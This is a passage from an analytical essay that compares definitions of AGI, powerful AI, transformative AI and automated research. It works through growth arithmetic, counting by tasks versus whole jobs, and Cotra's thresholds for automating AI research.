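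Unlike Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI, none of these definitions requires millions of copies. The AI Futures Project comes closest by limiting the hardware, and the surveys do something similar by requiring machines to be cheaper than people. Under a definition with no such limit, a single system that needed a whole data center to do one accountant's work could count as AGI. However clever it was, it would not be powerful AI by Amodei's definition.

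### Ninety percent of every job

Whether a definition counts tasks or whole jobs can matter more than the percentage it requires. Suppose that every job consists of ten equally long tasks, and that AI can do nine of the ten in every job. AI can then do 90 percent of all work, which satisfies a definition that requires "most" work, but it can't do any job completely. If it also met the quality and cost requirements, this AI would be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in each occupation. It would score zero on the 95 percent test for TED-AI, which counts whole jobs.

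Now suppose another AI can do every task in 60 percent of jobs and none in the others. It does fewer tasks than the first AI, 60 percent instead of 90, but many more complete jobs. Which AI is closer to AGI depends on whether we count tasks or complete jobs.

The tasks that AI can't do are spread unevenly across jobs. If a job has *n* tasks and AI has an independent chance *p* of being able to do each one, it can do the whole job with probability *pⁿ*. For jobs with 20 tasks, AI that can do 90 percent of tasks can do about 12 percent of jobs completely. At 95 percent of tasks it can do 36 percent of jobs, and at 99 percent it can do 82 percent. To do 95 percent of jobs, it must be able to do about 99.7 percent of tasks. The tasks within a job probably resemble one another, so AI that can do some of them is more likely to be able to do the rest, and the gap between the share of tasks and the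 share of jobs it can do may be smaller than this. But whether AI can completely do a large share of jobs would still depend on the last few percent of tasks.

Even if AI can't do any job completely, some people could still lose theirs. If ten accountants each have a tenth of their work left, one of them could do all of it, and the firm could dismiss the other nine. It could also keep all ten and take on ten times as many clients. The number of jobs AI can do completely measures what it can do without people, but employment also depends on how much more of the work customers want once it becomes cheap.

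The leftover tasks are also hard to foresee. In February 2026 an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate three parts of his job, including copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a dull task that takes him about two hours. One AI agent couldn't reliably copy and paste the text, and another copied it but made up the footnotes. A list of a researcher's main tasks might well omit this chore, but a system would have to manage it to do the whole job.

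He also expects the work to change. If AI learns to prepare good questions for a podcast, the hosts will focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He concludes that people who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do that task will expect automation too early. He sees some evidence for this in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Slow adoption could explain part of that, but the benchmark also consists of clean, self-contained tasks, while a job includes the messy work between them.

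Counting tasks and counting jobs give the same result when a definition requires all of them, as both survey milestones do. This assumes that a job is just a set of tasks, which Grace and colleagues admit is debatable. A definition that requires only "most" needs to specify what it counts, and several of the best-known definitions don't.

### Whether AGI is too vague to forecast

Some people conclude that forecasting AGI is pointless. Toner argues that treating AGI as something we will know when we see it is "patently not working". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no definition. Cotra tries to avoid the term. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that people interpret even phrases like "cognitive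 tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways, and she prefers milestones that describe concrete consequences.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI. People differ in their abilities, education and tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them with machines. Humans are not fully general either, because they are good at the things their environment and culture have prepared them for.

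A tester can choose a group of people, a set of tasks and a scoring rule. Burnell and colleagues propose doing this with a sample of adults. The choice is partly arbitrary, but a forecast needs only a fixed standard that everyone can check. It also doesn't matter for most forecasts that humans lack some ideal form of generality. An employer who wants to know when AI will be able to do the accounts doesn't need it to be good at every conceivable task.

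In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) make the practical case for a stated definition. They use the score from *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote, so that forecasters can disagree about the same thing, and they don't claim that it captures what everyone means by AGI. After reviewing the domains where GPT-5 lost points, they conclude that ordinary engineering will probably fix most of the problems, including poor visual reasoning and made-up facts. Only long-term memory storage seems to them to need a breakthrough. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028. Someone who expects memory to take ten years to solve can say exactly where they disagree with him.

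Graders could disagree about whether the forecast came true, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, not a fixed set of questions. They expect different graders to give somewhat different scores, which could matter a lot for a model near 95 percent. A forecast of TED-AI is even harder to settle, because nobody can send a future system back to the present to see how many jobs it automates. Both are still much easier to judge than "AGI by 2028" with no definition of AGI. But neither covers everything people want to know when they ask about AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so an employer with a correct forecast of the score still wouldn't know when AI could take over the accounts.

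## Transformative AI as a definition by effect on the world

Definitions of transformative AI describe how much a system changes the world, while definitions of AGI and powerful AI describe what it can do. A system that could only design new materials would be transformative AI if it set off a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. A system that matched people at every task might not be transformative if it was never used outside the laboratory.

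The standard definition comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to" or more significant than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was deciding what to fund, so he cared about the size of the effect and not how closely the AI resembled a person. One of the three technical advisers he had talked to most was Amodei, who defined powerful AI eight years later.

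Because "comparable" leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI has to satisfy at least one of three conditions:

- Science: AI could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- Work: AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
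- AI technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology based on AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one. For example, if AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 but every employer refused to use it, it would meet the detailed definition's condition on work without having brought about any change.

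Many readers took the short definition to mean a much smaller change than intended. Muehlhauser (2019) partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a more modest change, in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the two world wars, or the "second and third industrial revolutions" did.

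In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, quantified the comparison for her report on "biological anchors", which forecast AI partly from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. The world economy grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, if people used it wherever it would be profitable. Growth is now 2 to 3 percent a year, so it would have to reach 20 to 30 percent.

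### The arithmetic of faster growth

If an economy grows at a yearly rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 693 | 1.01 |
| 1 percent | 70 | 1.10 |
| 3 percent | 23 | 1.34 |
| 6 percent | 12 | 1.79 |
| 20 percent | 3.8 | 6.19 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 13.79 |

An economy that grows by 3 percent a year roughly doubles in 25 years, while one that grows by 30 percent a year becomes about 700 times as large.

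The Industrial Revolution was much slower than this. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives the doubling time of the world economy as 223 years in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913, an almost sevenfold drop over 93 years. Cotra's test requires a drop of similar size, from 23 years to between 2.6 and 3.8, but she expects the world economy to more than double within four years of the software's arrival if people use it wherever it is profitable. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) includes a much faster transition in its account of Karnofsky's definition, although his wording does not require one.

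The test also needs a minimum duration. If AI raised growth to 30 percent for one year and then had no further effect, the economy would end up only 26 percent larger than it would have been at 3 percent growth. That gain would be too small to compare with the industrial revolution. Davidson also sensibly excludes growth from recovery after a war or disaster.

Economists now use the term for much smaller accelerations too. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, a later working paper by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, requires productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical rate, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. They measure total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital. If it normally contributes one percentage point of 3 percent annual growth and nothing else changes, overall growth would rise to 5 to 7 percent,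 and the economy would double in 10 to 14 years. That growth would be extraordinary but still far too slow to meet Cotra's test.

### Grades of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, respond to this spread of meanings by dividing the term into three. All three levels require "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

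- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI could also change the basic measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or reverse trends that had seemed irreversible.

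Only the radical level corresponds to what Karnofsky and Cotra mean by transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would call an invention as important as electricity transformative, but it would fall far short of Cotra's definition. They also thought that wider use of then-existing AI surveillance could be narrowly transformative without any further technical progress. So someone who says transformative AI has arrived and someone who expects it in 2050 may disagree only about what the term means.

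Irreversibility is a useful requirement, but it does little to separate large changes from small ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a technology that the world can no longer easily abandon, yet its effects are far smaller than those of nuclear weapons. At the narrow level, the size of a change depends almost entirely on how important the affected domain is.

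The levels also needn't arrive in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to a broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radically transformative AI might come without a milder version first. In that case, anyone who waited for AI to have an effect as large as electricity's before preparing for a larger one would start too late.

### Potential and realised effect

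The definitions so far combine the claim that AI could transform the world if people used it widely with the claim that it has already done so. The first depends almost entirely on what AI can do, while the second also depends on adoption, law and investment.

Karnofsky's wording for transformative AI shifted from the effect AI has to the effect it could have. In 2016, AI had to precipitate a transition. In August 2021, his *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* described it as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", a description AI could meet before it had changed anything. He focused on what he calls PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of something enough like PASTA to be transformative at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about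 two-thirds by 2100. These are mainly forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so treating 2060 as the middle estimate for when the world will have changed assumes that adoption will take no time.

Cotra's definition also concerns potential effects, because it assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable. Whether a program meets the definition still depends partly on the economy, since the same program would raise growth more where there are plenty of robots and power plants. An Open Philanthropy report on economic growth omits the condition about use when it describes her definition as AI that "drives" world output to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, which sounds as if the growth is already happening.

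Muehlhauser adds a third possibility in a footnote. He expected that within a few decades AI might make an enormous change more or less inevitable, even if most of it came later. He suggests that the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, though most people had not yet felt them.

These distinctions can move the date by decades. Suppose a company builds AI in 2035 that could raise world growth to 30 percent. By 2040, so many firms and governments depend on it that nothing is likely to stop the change, and in 2050 growth reaches 30 percent. Three forecasters who predicted transformative AI in 2035, 2040 and 2050 could all claim to have been right.

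Davidson forecasts how fast AI's capabilities will improve separately from how fast its effects will grow. He thinks the effects probably matter more but are harder to predict. To predict them, a forecaster has to understand regulators, construction firms and hospital managers as well as the AI research needed to forecast capabilities.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal made the same distinction in 2024, describing transformative AI in terms of outcomes and AGI in terms of technology. But at a conference in September 2025, they asked other economists to assume that transformative AI existed, and offered Amodei's "country of geniuses" as one description of it. Their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* explains that participants had to work out what such a technology would do to their fields. Describing the technology by its abilities makes sense for that purpose, since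 a definition that already included the effects would leave less to work out. The description is not evidence that powerful AI would meet Cotra's test.

### Objections to the growth test

When Karnofsky's 2021 essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argued that existing computers and software might already qualify as transformative if the Industrial Revolution is the standard. By one common dating, the Industrial Revolution lasted from 1760 to 1840, and the world economy nearly tripled in that time. It grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, an equally long period that also included the collapse of one superpower and the rise of another.

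This is a good objection to "a new, qualitatively different future", which someone born in 1940 could reasonably claim to have lived to see, but a poor one to Cotra's version, which measures acceleration rather than total growth. In Davidson's figures, the doubling time of the world economy was 31 years in 1940, 15 in 1977 and 19 in 2019. Growth sped up by a factor of about two, not ten, then slowed a little as computers spread. By the critic's own figures, the economy had more than tripled by 1965, when very few people had ever used a computer.

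The critic also doubted that anyone could attribute faster growth to software. If growth rose tenfold while software remained the same small share of the economy, software might still be essential to the boom, but so might energy, education and trade. Davidson replies that he expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or one of a few other breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology. If growth accelerates and none of the other breakthroughs has happened, he would credit AI with the vast majority of the acceleration.

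That seems reasonable if AI arrives alone. If cheap fusion power arrived in the same decade, it would be much less clear how to divide the credit. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has ever caused a change on this scale. Economic historians disagree even about the steam engine, so a strict rule about attribution might disqualify the technology most people associate with the Industrial Revolution. AI may be easier to credit because it is a method that produces many technologies, including language software and machine vision, whose effects could be counted together.

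The critic's most important objection was that AI could remake the world without faster growth. He imagined growth falling to 1 percent a year for 150 years, which would leave the economy only about four and a half times as large. In that time, AI could gradually take over the decisions that people now make and fix in place values that most people today would reject. Many of those who worry about transformative AI worry about this outcome, but it would not meet the growth test.

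Karnofsky conceded a good deal. He agreed that the term was vague and that he couldn't simply hand it to superforecasters. But he thought that it pointed to something important, that he had seen no better way of pointing to it, and that most people would get a pretty good idea of what he meant. He preferred Cotra's definition and noted that she had allowed, in a footnote, for AI that is transformative without making output grow as described. The critic was not satisfied. He thought "transformative AI" no clearer than "advanced AI" or, as it happens, "powerful AI", and he asked why a term unsuitable for superforecasters was suitable for a forecast with a probability attached to a year. (He objected separately that PASTA leaves the size of the speed-up open.)

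The critic seems right about forecasts that somebody will have to score. Two people who bet on transformative AI by 2036 can't settle the bet with only a pretty good idea of what the term means. For planning, though, a vague milestone may be more useful. In a later discussion on the same forum, another forecaster explained that he wanted to know the deadline for solving certain safety problems. A forecast based on an exact definition, such as AI that can replace 99 percent of remote jobs, wouldn't give him that. He would have to estimate how hard the last 1 percent is, which hardly matters for safety, and then work out how the resulting date relates to that deadline.

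Even where growth is the right thing to measure, official statistics may miss some of it. Agrawal and colleagues cite Coyle and Poquiz, who find that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, leaves out much of what AI could change, including free digital goods. If a family stops paying a tax adviser $300 a year because a free AI system gives better advice, the family is better off, but measured output may fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list dozens of indicators instead of relying on one, from wages and interest rates to the number of new industries, and expect no sharp boundary in any of them. That would give a fuller picture of the change but make its date harder to settle.

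### A banned system and a political one

If an AI could raise world growth to 30 percent but every government banned its use and enforced the ban, it would not be transformative under Karnofsky's short definition, because it would have precipitated nothing. It would probably be transformative under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, which requires only the potential for such effects. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, whether ability is enough depends on the condition. The system could meet the condition on work without being used, but it could meet the condition on science only after people credited a technology it had developed with changing the world.

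Cotra's definition depends on what "profitable" means. A system whose use carries a ruinous fine would not be profitable anywhere, so it would not count as transformative, but it would count if we ignored the law and considered only what the software could earn. The second interpretation is probably closer to her purpose, since she wanted to forecast software, not legislation. But anyone who adopts her definition should state whether it takes into account the laws in force at the time.

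Even if some countries banned the system, world growth could still reach Cotra's range within a few years. Suppose countries with half of the world's output allow the system and grow by 30 percent a year, while the rest ban it and keep growing by 3 percent. World growth would be 16.5 percent in the first year, below Cotra's range. It would pass 20 percent by the fourth year, because the countries using AI would then account for two-thirds of the world economy. After ten years it would be almost 28 percent.

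The world would therefore pass the test while billions of people benefited little. They might miss out even without a ban. In a simple model from Coefficient Giving, slow adoption alone leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been with no delay. A definition based on world output does not distinguish this outcome from a transformation that reaches everyone.

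A hypothetical AI could change politics without affecting economic output. It would monitor every message and every street, and identify the organisers of a protest before they had met. Dictatorships that used it would never fall, but the world economy would keep growing by 3 percent a year.

This system fails the growth test. It might satisfy Karnofsky's detailed definition, which mentions surveillance, but only if the resulting change were comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He writes that this would depend on the details. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use surveillance as an example of narrowly transformative AI, though they accept that lasting authoritarian rule could affect much more of life than that label suggests. A 2018 definition by Allan Dafoe, which they quote, includes the system most clearly, because it covers AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare,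 wealth or power".

Permanent dictatorship over much of the world would surely be one of the largest changes in history, so it seems better to treat a tenfold acceleration of growth as one sign of transformative AI than as its definition. Davidson, who uses growth to measure AI's effects, warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. With the surveillance system, they might never appear.

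## Automated science as research that no longer needs people

Many kinds of AI could be transformative, but Karnofsky based his forecast on one that *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) calls PASTA, or Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

PASTA can be a single system or several that do the job together. Karnofsky imagined one AI that writes papers, another that critiques blueprints, judges that check papers for errors, and "manager" AIs that divide up the work. He expected companies to build different systems for different customers, rather than anyone developing all of this as one project. At some point, the systems together would be able to do everything in science that used to require a person. PASTA could therefore arrive without anyone announcing or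 even noticing it.

Karnofsky thought that something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this century the most important in history. He argued that new ideas depend on human minds, which are scarce. Computers help, but people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI could do all of it, including the research needed to build more and better AI, then more ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would lead to more ideas. This loop doesn't require AI that can comfort a patient or teach a class of seven-year-olds. Karnofsky wanted to avoid the "unnecessary baggage" of the AGI debate, as Amodei did three years later.

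PASTA may not be much narrower than AGI, though, and Karnofsky says only that it "might be". Besides the science, research involves winning grants, getting a supplier to replace the wrong chemical, and deciding which of two failing projects to stop. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most office jobs.

### The size of the speed-up

The critic who found "transformative AI" too vague also objected that the definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much faster science would become. The speed-up could be marginal or enormous, and he thought Karnofsky sometimes assumed the latter without saying so. He also doubted that full automation has to be dramatic. Scientists once did all their calculations and drew all their illustrations by hand. By their standards, machines already do the vast majority of science, yet growth hasn't exploded. The step from 90 to 99 percent automation could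 also take years and happen at an ordinary pace.

Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make science progress dramatically faster than ever before. He admitted that this was not self-evident and that his essays had not rigorously proved it. He believed it mainly because of the feedback loop between ideas and AI, projections of how the economy might grow if population no longer limited it, and the power of particular technologies that might result.

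The critic is right about the definition. Suppose a company had AI scientists exactly as good, fast and cheap as human ones, but only enough chips to run 10,000 of them. It would have PASTA, but it would add less than 0.1 percent to the world's research workforce of about 12 million people. Amodei's definition of powerful AI avoids this problem because it specifies millions of copies and how fast they work.

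The history of automation is weaker evidence for the critic. Calculators and simulations always left some work for people, so the amount of research still depended on how many people did it. With PASTA it no longer would, although this change might be gradual if AI took over the last human tasks one at a time. The speed of research would then also depend on bottlenecks such as waiting for cells to grow.

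### Three scopes of automated research

"Automated science" can mean that AI has taken over AI research alone, all research that a person could do remotely, or all research, including laboratory and engineering work by hand. Suppose a team wants a drug that stops a bacterium from resisting an antibiotic. Its project might have ten steps:

| Step | Narrowest scope that includes it |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the literature and choose an enzyme to block | Remote research |
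| 2. Invent a better AI model for predicting which molecules will block it | AI research |
| 3. Run the model on ten million molecules and pick 200 | Remote research |
| 4. Order 180 of them from suppliers | Remote research |
| 5. Make the other 20, which nobody sells | All research |
| 6. Grow the bacteria, add the molecules and count the survivors | All research |
| 7. Analyse the results and choose the best molecule | Remote research |
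| 8. Test it in mice | All research |
| 9. Design a manufacturing process | Remote research |
| 10. Build a small factory and get it to work | All research |

AI that could automate only AI research would do one of the project's ten steps, inventing the prediction model. AI that could do all remote research would do six, including planning the experiments, placing the orders and interpreting the results. People would still have to do the physical lab work unless AI could do that too.

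An AI company might fully automate its own research and still have a system that was no use to biologists. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about this at a July 2025 workshop, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected that companies would first have to collect a lot of data from each new field.

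Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two questions: how much data an AI needs to learn a new task, and how far a field depends on trial and error, with each experiment planned from the results of the last. AI might move quickly from AI research to biology if it could learn biology from a few examples and test its ideas in simulation, but there would be a lag if it needed thousands of examples and a real experiment to test each idea.

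Work by hand can also become remote research without any improvement in AI. Some materials scientists are starting to use "self-driving labs", in which machines carry out the experiments. If the drug team could control such a lab over the internet, step 6 would become remote research. So a forecast of when AI will automate all remote research depends partly on what equipment laboratories buy.

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, can do research remotely but may still need people to carry out its instructions at the bench. It is less clear whether PASTA would need them. Karnofsky's wording covers everything in science that formerly required a human, which would include handling mice, but most of his examples are desk work, such as downloading papers, writing instructions for experiments and designing manufacturing processes. A forecaster who goes by the examples could expect PASTA years earlier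 than one who takes the wording literally, because only the literal reading requires robots that can do the physical work.

Even "AI research" has an unclear boundary. Toner and colleagues count designing and manufacturing better hardware as part of AI research and development, so automating all of it would require machines that can run a chip factory. Cotra puts hardware in a separate domain, AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She applies her three thresholds to each domain, giving six milestones. AI that designed and trained its successors while people made the chips would have automated AI research by Cotra's definition but not by Toner and colleagues' definition.

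### Counting automated tasks

The CSET report counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation, from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to full automation, in which AI systems drive the entire process. Toner and colleagues deliberately don't separate AI that helps a researcher from AI that replaces one, because the two mix in practice. That is reasonable for a report on a trend, but it means that almost any company that uses AI could truthfully claim to have "automated" AI research.

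One way to be more exact is to list the tasks involved in research and check how many AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt. It is named after the American database of occupations, whose descriptions of a computer scientist's tasks are too broad to be useful here. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task gets a rating, where 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large chunks while a person directs it closely, and 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

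An average of these ratings could mislead. If 57 of 60 tasks scored 5 and the other three scored 2, the average would be 4.85. But if those three tasks were choosing the research direction, deciding which results to believe and deciding when to give up, a company with no people might achieve nothing useful. The list itself could also be too demanding, or too easy if people find new tasks as AI takes over the old ones. As an example of a task that may be unnecessary, Epoch AI points to writing a memo of key takeaways, since AI systems could communicate with each other in other ways.

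Toner and colleagues instead arrange the tasks as a ladder, roughly from easiest to hardest to automate: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Writing in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next, since direct evidence about the top might not appear until shortly before full automation. This assumes that the rungs are similar enough for the pace on one to be evidence about the pace on the next. Some workshop participants thought that AI was automating unusually well-defined tasks, in which case rapid progress would only mean that AI reaches the hard tasks sooner.

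A company's behavior is another kind of evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and what share of the research budget goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of labor. Chan and colleagues accept that none of these measures is enough alone. For example, a company could double its spending on chips to run experiments that people had designed, which would raise the capital share without automating anything. Toner and colleagues suggest a measure that is probably more telling, the amount of computing power that goes to experiments designed mainly by AI. Companies are short of computing power, so they would be unlikely to give much of it to an AI whose judgment they didn't trust.

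### Removing the people

Cotra's thresholds don't need a list of tasks, because they depend only on how progress changes when the people or the AI systems are removed. Let *B* be a company's rate of progress with both, *H* its rate with people alone and *A* its rate with AI alone. AI reaches adequacy when *A* > 0, parity when *A* > *H*, and supremacy when *A* > *B*. Under her definition of full automation, firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25 percent, so *A* > 0.75*B*.

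*A* and *H* don't have to add up to *B*, because people and machines make each other more productive. Four invented systems show how much the choice of threshold matters. In each one, a company makes 100 units of progress a year using both people and AI.

| System | People alone | AI alone | Adequacy | Parity | Slowdown under 25 percent | Supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 60 | 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
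| Partner | 20 | 40 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Substitute | 85 | 78 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Successor | 15 | 110 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Partner passes the parity test because the company would lose 80 percent of its progress without the AI and 60 percent without the people. But a company that slowed down by 60 percent after firing its staff would hire them back, and it has not automated its research by Cotra's 25 percent test.

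The Substitute does the reverse. Cotra describes the 25 percent test as somewhat beyond parity, but a system could pass it without reaching parity. This might happen if a shortage of computing power for experiments limited progress so much that either the people or the AI alone could make good use of nearly all the computing power available. The company would then lose little by firing its staff, and even less by switching off the AI. Cotra presumably did not have this case in mind, because she expects AI to add a great deal.

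The test also needs a duration, because almost any company would pass on the day after its staff left, while the training runs they had started were still going. When Cotra wrote, she thought that teams of AI agents left alone would probably get catastrophically stuck within weeks, though she wasn't sure. A system that kept up 90 percent of the usual pace for a month and then stopped would pass a one-month test but fail a one-year test.

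A company is unlikely to fire everyone to test whether its AI can do research without people. Cotra expects adequacy, the point at which AI can only just manage this, to be especially hard to detect, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AI at that point. A company could instead give a group of AI agents one project and a year's computing power, and compare their results with a human team's. This would be informative, but the agents might complete the project by using methods that people elsewhere in the company were still inventing.

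Her test also removes only the technical staff. Somebody still has to raise money, buy hardware and manage the offices, and Toner and colleagues count these tasks among the functions AI research depends on. A company could pass the test while its executives still chose which products to build and its lawyers still negotiated for land.

### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project divides AI research into writing code and "research taste", which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, and sets a milestone for each. The coding milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI that would let a present-day AI company with no human coders progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI may use at most 5 percent of the company's computing power. This is Cotra's parity, applied only to coding.

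The Superhuman AI Researcher must qualify as an Automated Coder and also have research taste, which means choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the company's human researchers would if they were all as skilled as the best of them. It may use 1 percent of the computing power for this, less than for coding, because people currently spend more labor on coding than on choosing experiments. The AI Futures Project thinks such a system could fully automate AI research and make human researchers obsolete.

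Suppose an AI writes code as fast as all of a company's coders, uses 4 percent of the computing power, and chooses experiments almost at random. The researchers could carry on with the AI if the coders left, so it qualifies as an Automated Coder. But if the researchers left too, progress would fall by 90 percent, and the AI would fail Cotra's 25 percent test.

Another AI might replace the whole technical staff but need 20 percent of the company's computing power, 15 percent for coding and 5 percent for the staff's other work. If progress depended only on the computing power left for experiments, firing the staff would slow the company by 20 percent. This AI passes Cotra's test but uses too much computing power to be an Automated Coder.

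An AI could even reach supremacy without being a Superhuman AI Researcher. Suppose a company's staff take turns choosing experiments, and their average experiment is worth 1 unit of progress, while the best researcher's are worth 3. Replacing everyone with an AI whose experiments were worth 1.2 units would speed the company up. But the AI would still choose far worse experiments than the best researcher, and the company would progress faster if it kept her and let her choose them all.

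The AI Futures Project has also changed its definitions. Its earlier coding milestone, the superhuman coder, had to match the output the company's coders would have if each were as good as the best of them, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies, which amounts to 900 times as much coding labor. The newer milestone, the Automated Coder, only has to match the output of the coders the company actually has. The project's forecasts from different years are therefore directly comparable only if they refer to the same milestone.

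### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set two goals: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

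OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

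This definition doesn't state how often the intern has to succeed, or with how much help. OpenAI counted at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer figures from the company. Its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. An AI intern that often needs help with an afternoon's work can still meet the definition, because human interns often need such help too.

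By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were also working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in its research organisation. This figure measures how long the agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day. To establish that agents contribute as much as people, OpenAI would have to estimate how much progress it would lose without the agents and how much without the people. High-level planning accounted for only a minimal share of what the agents wrote, which suggests that the company would lose a lot of progress without its researchers.

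OpenAI describes the automated researcher planned for 2028 as working "under human supervision", so the company could reach that goal too without full automation as Toner and colleagues define it. But a supervised system doesn't necessarily need people. If OpenAI kept researchers on to review every experiment for safety, and they rejected one in twenty, people would still be in charge of the research. Cotra's test is how much the company would slow down without those researchers, and in this case the company might speed up.

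## Which capability definitions imply which others

Even among milestones that depend only on what AI can do, strict implications are rare. Nearly any definition implies nearly any other if we assume enough about the world, so a conditional implication is informative only when the assumption is modest. If the assumption supplies most of what the second definition requires, it is fairer to say that the first does not imply the second.

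### From powerful AI to AGI

Amodei's clause about AI being better than Nobel laureates doesn't guarantee that it could also do ordinary work. Suppose an AI beats every laureate at biology, mathematics, programming, engineering and writing, but can read only text and loses track of its task whenever it has to switch between programs on a screen. It couldn't process an insurance claim that requires looking at photographs of a dented car, phoning the garage and entering the figures in three different systems. Much remote work is more like processing claims than proving theorems, so an AI could satisfy this clause and still fall short of AGI for remote work.

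The interface clause in the definition of powerful AI requires the AI to do everything a person can do through a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans. Another clause requires it to keep working for weeks on its own. An AI that meets the definition as written could therefore process claims, or do any other remote job, better than the best person in that job. It would also qualify as Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, which requires only the level of the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. The reverse does not hold, because an AI could reach that level without meeting the definition of powerful AI.

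This implication depends on reading "most capable humans" literally, though, and a looser reading fits the rest of Amodei's essay better. On the looser reading, we also have to assume that an AI with such scientific ability and a full set of interfaces would be at least decent at ordinary office work. That assumption is modest, but AI's abilities are so uneven that it could be false for some occupations for years.

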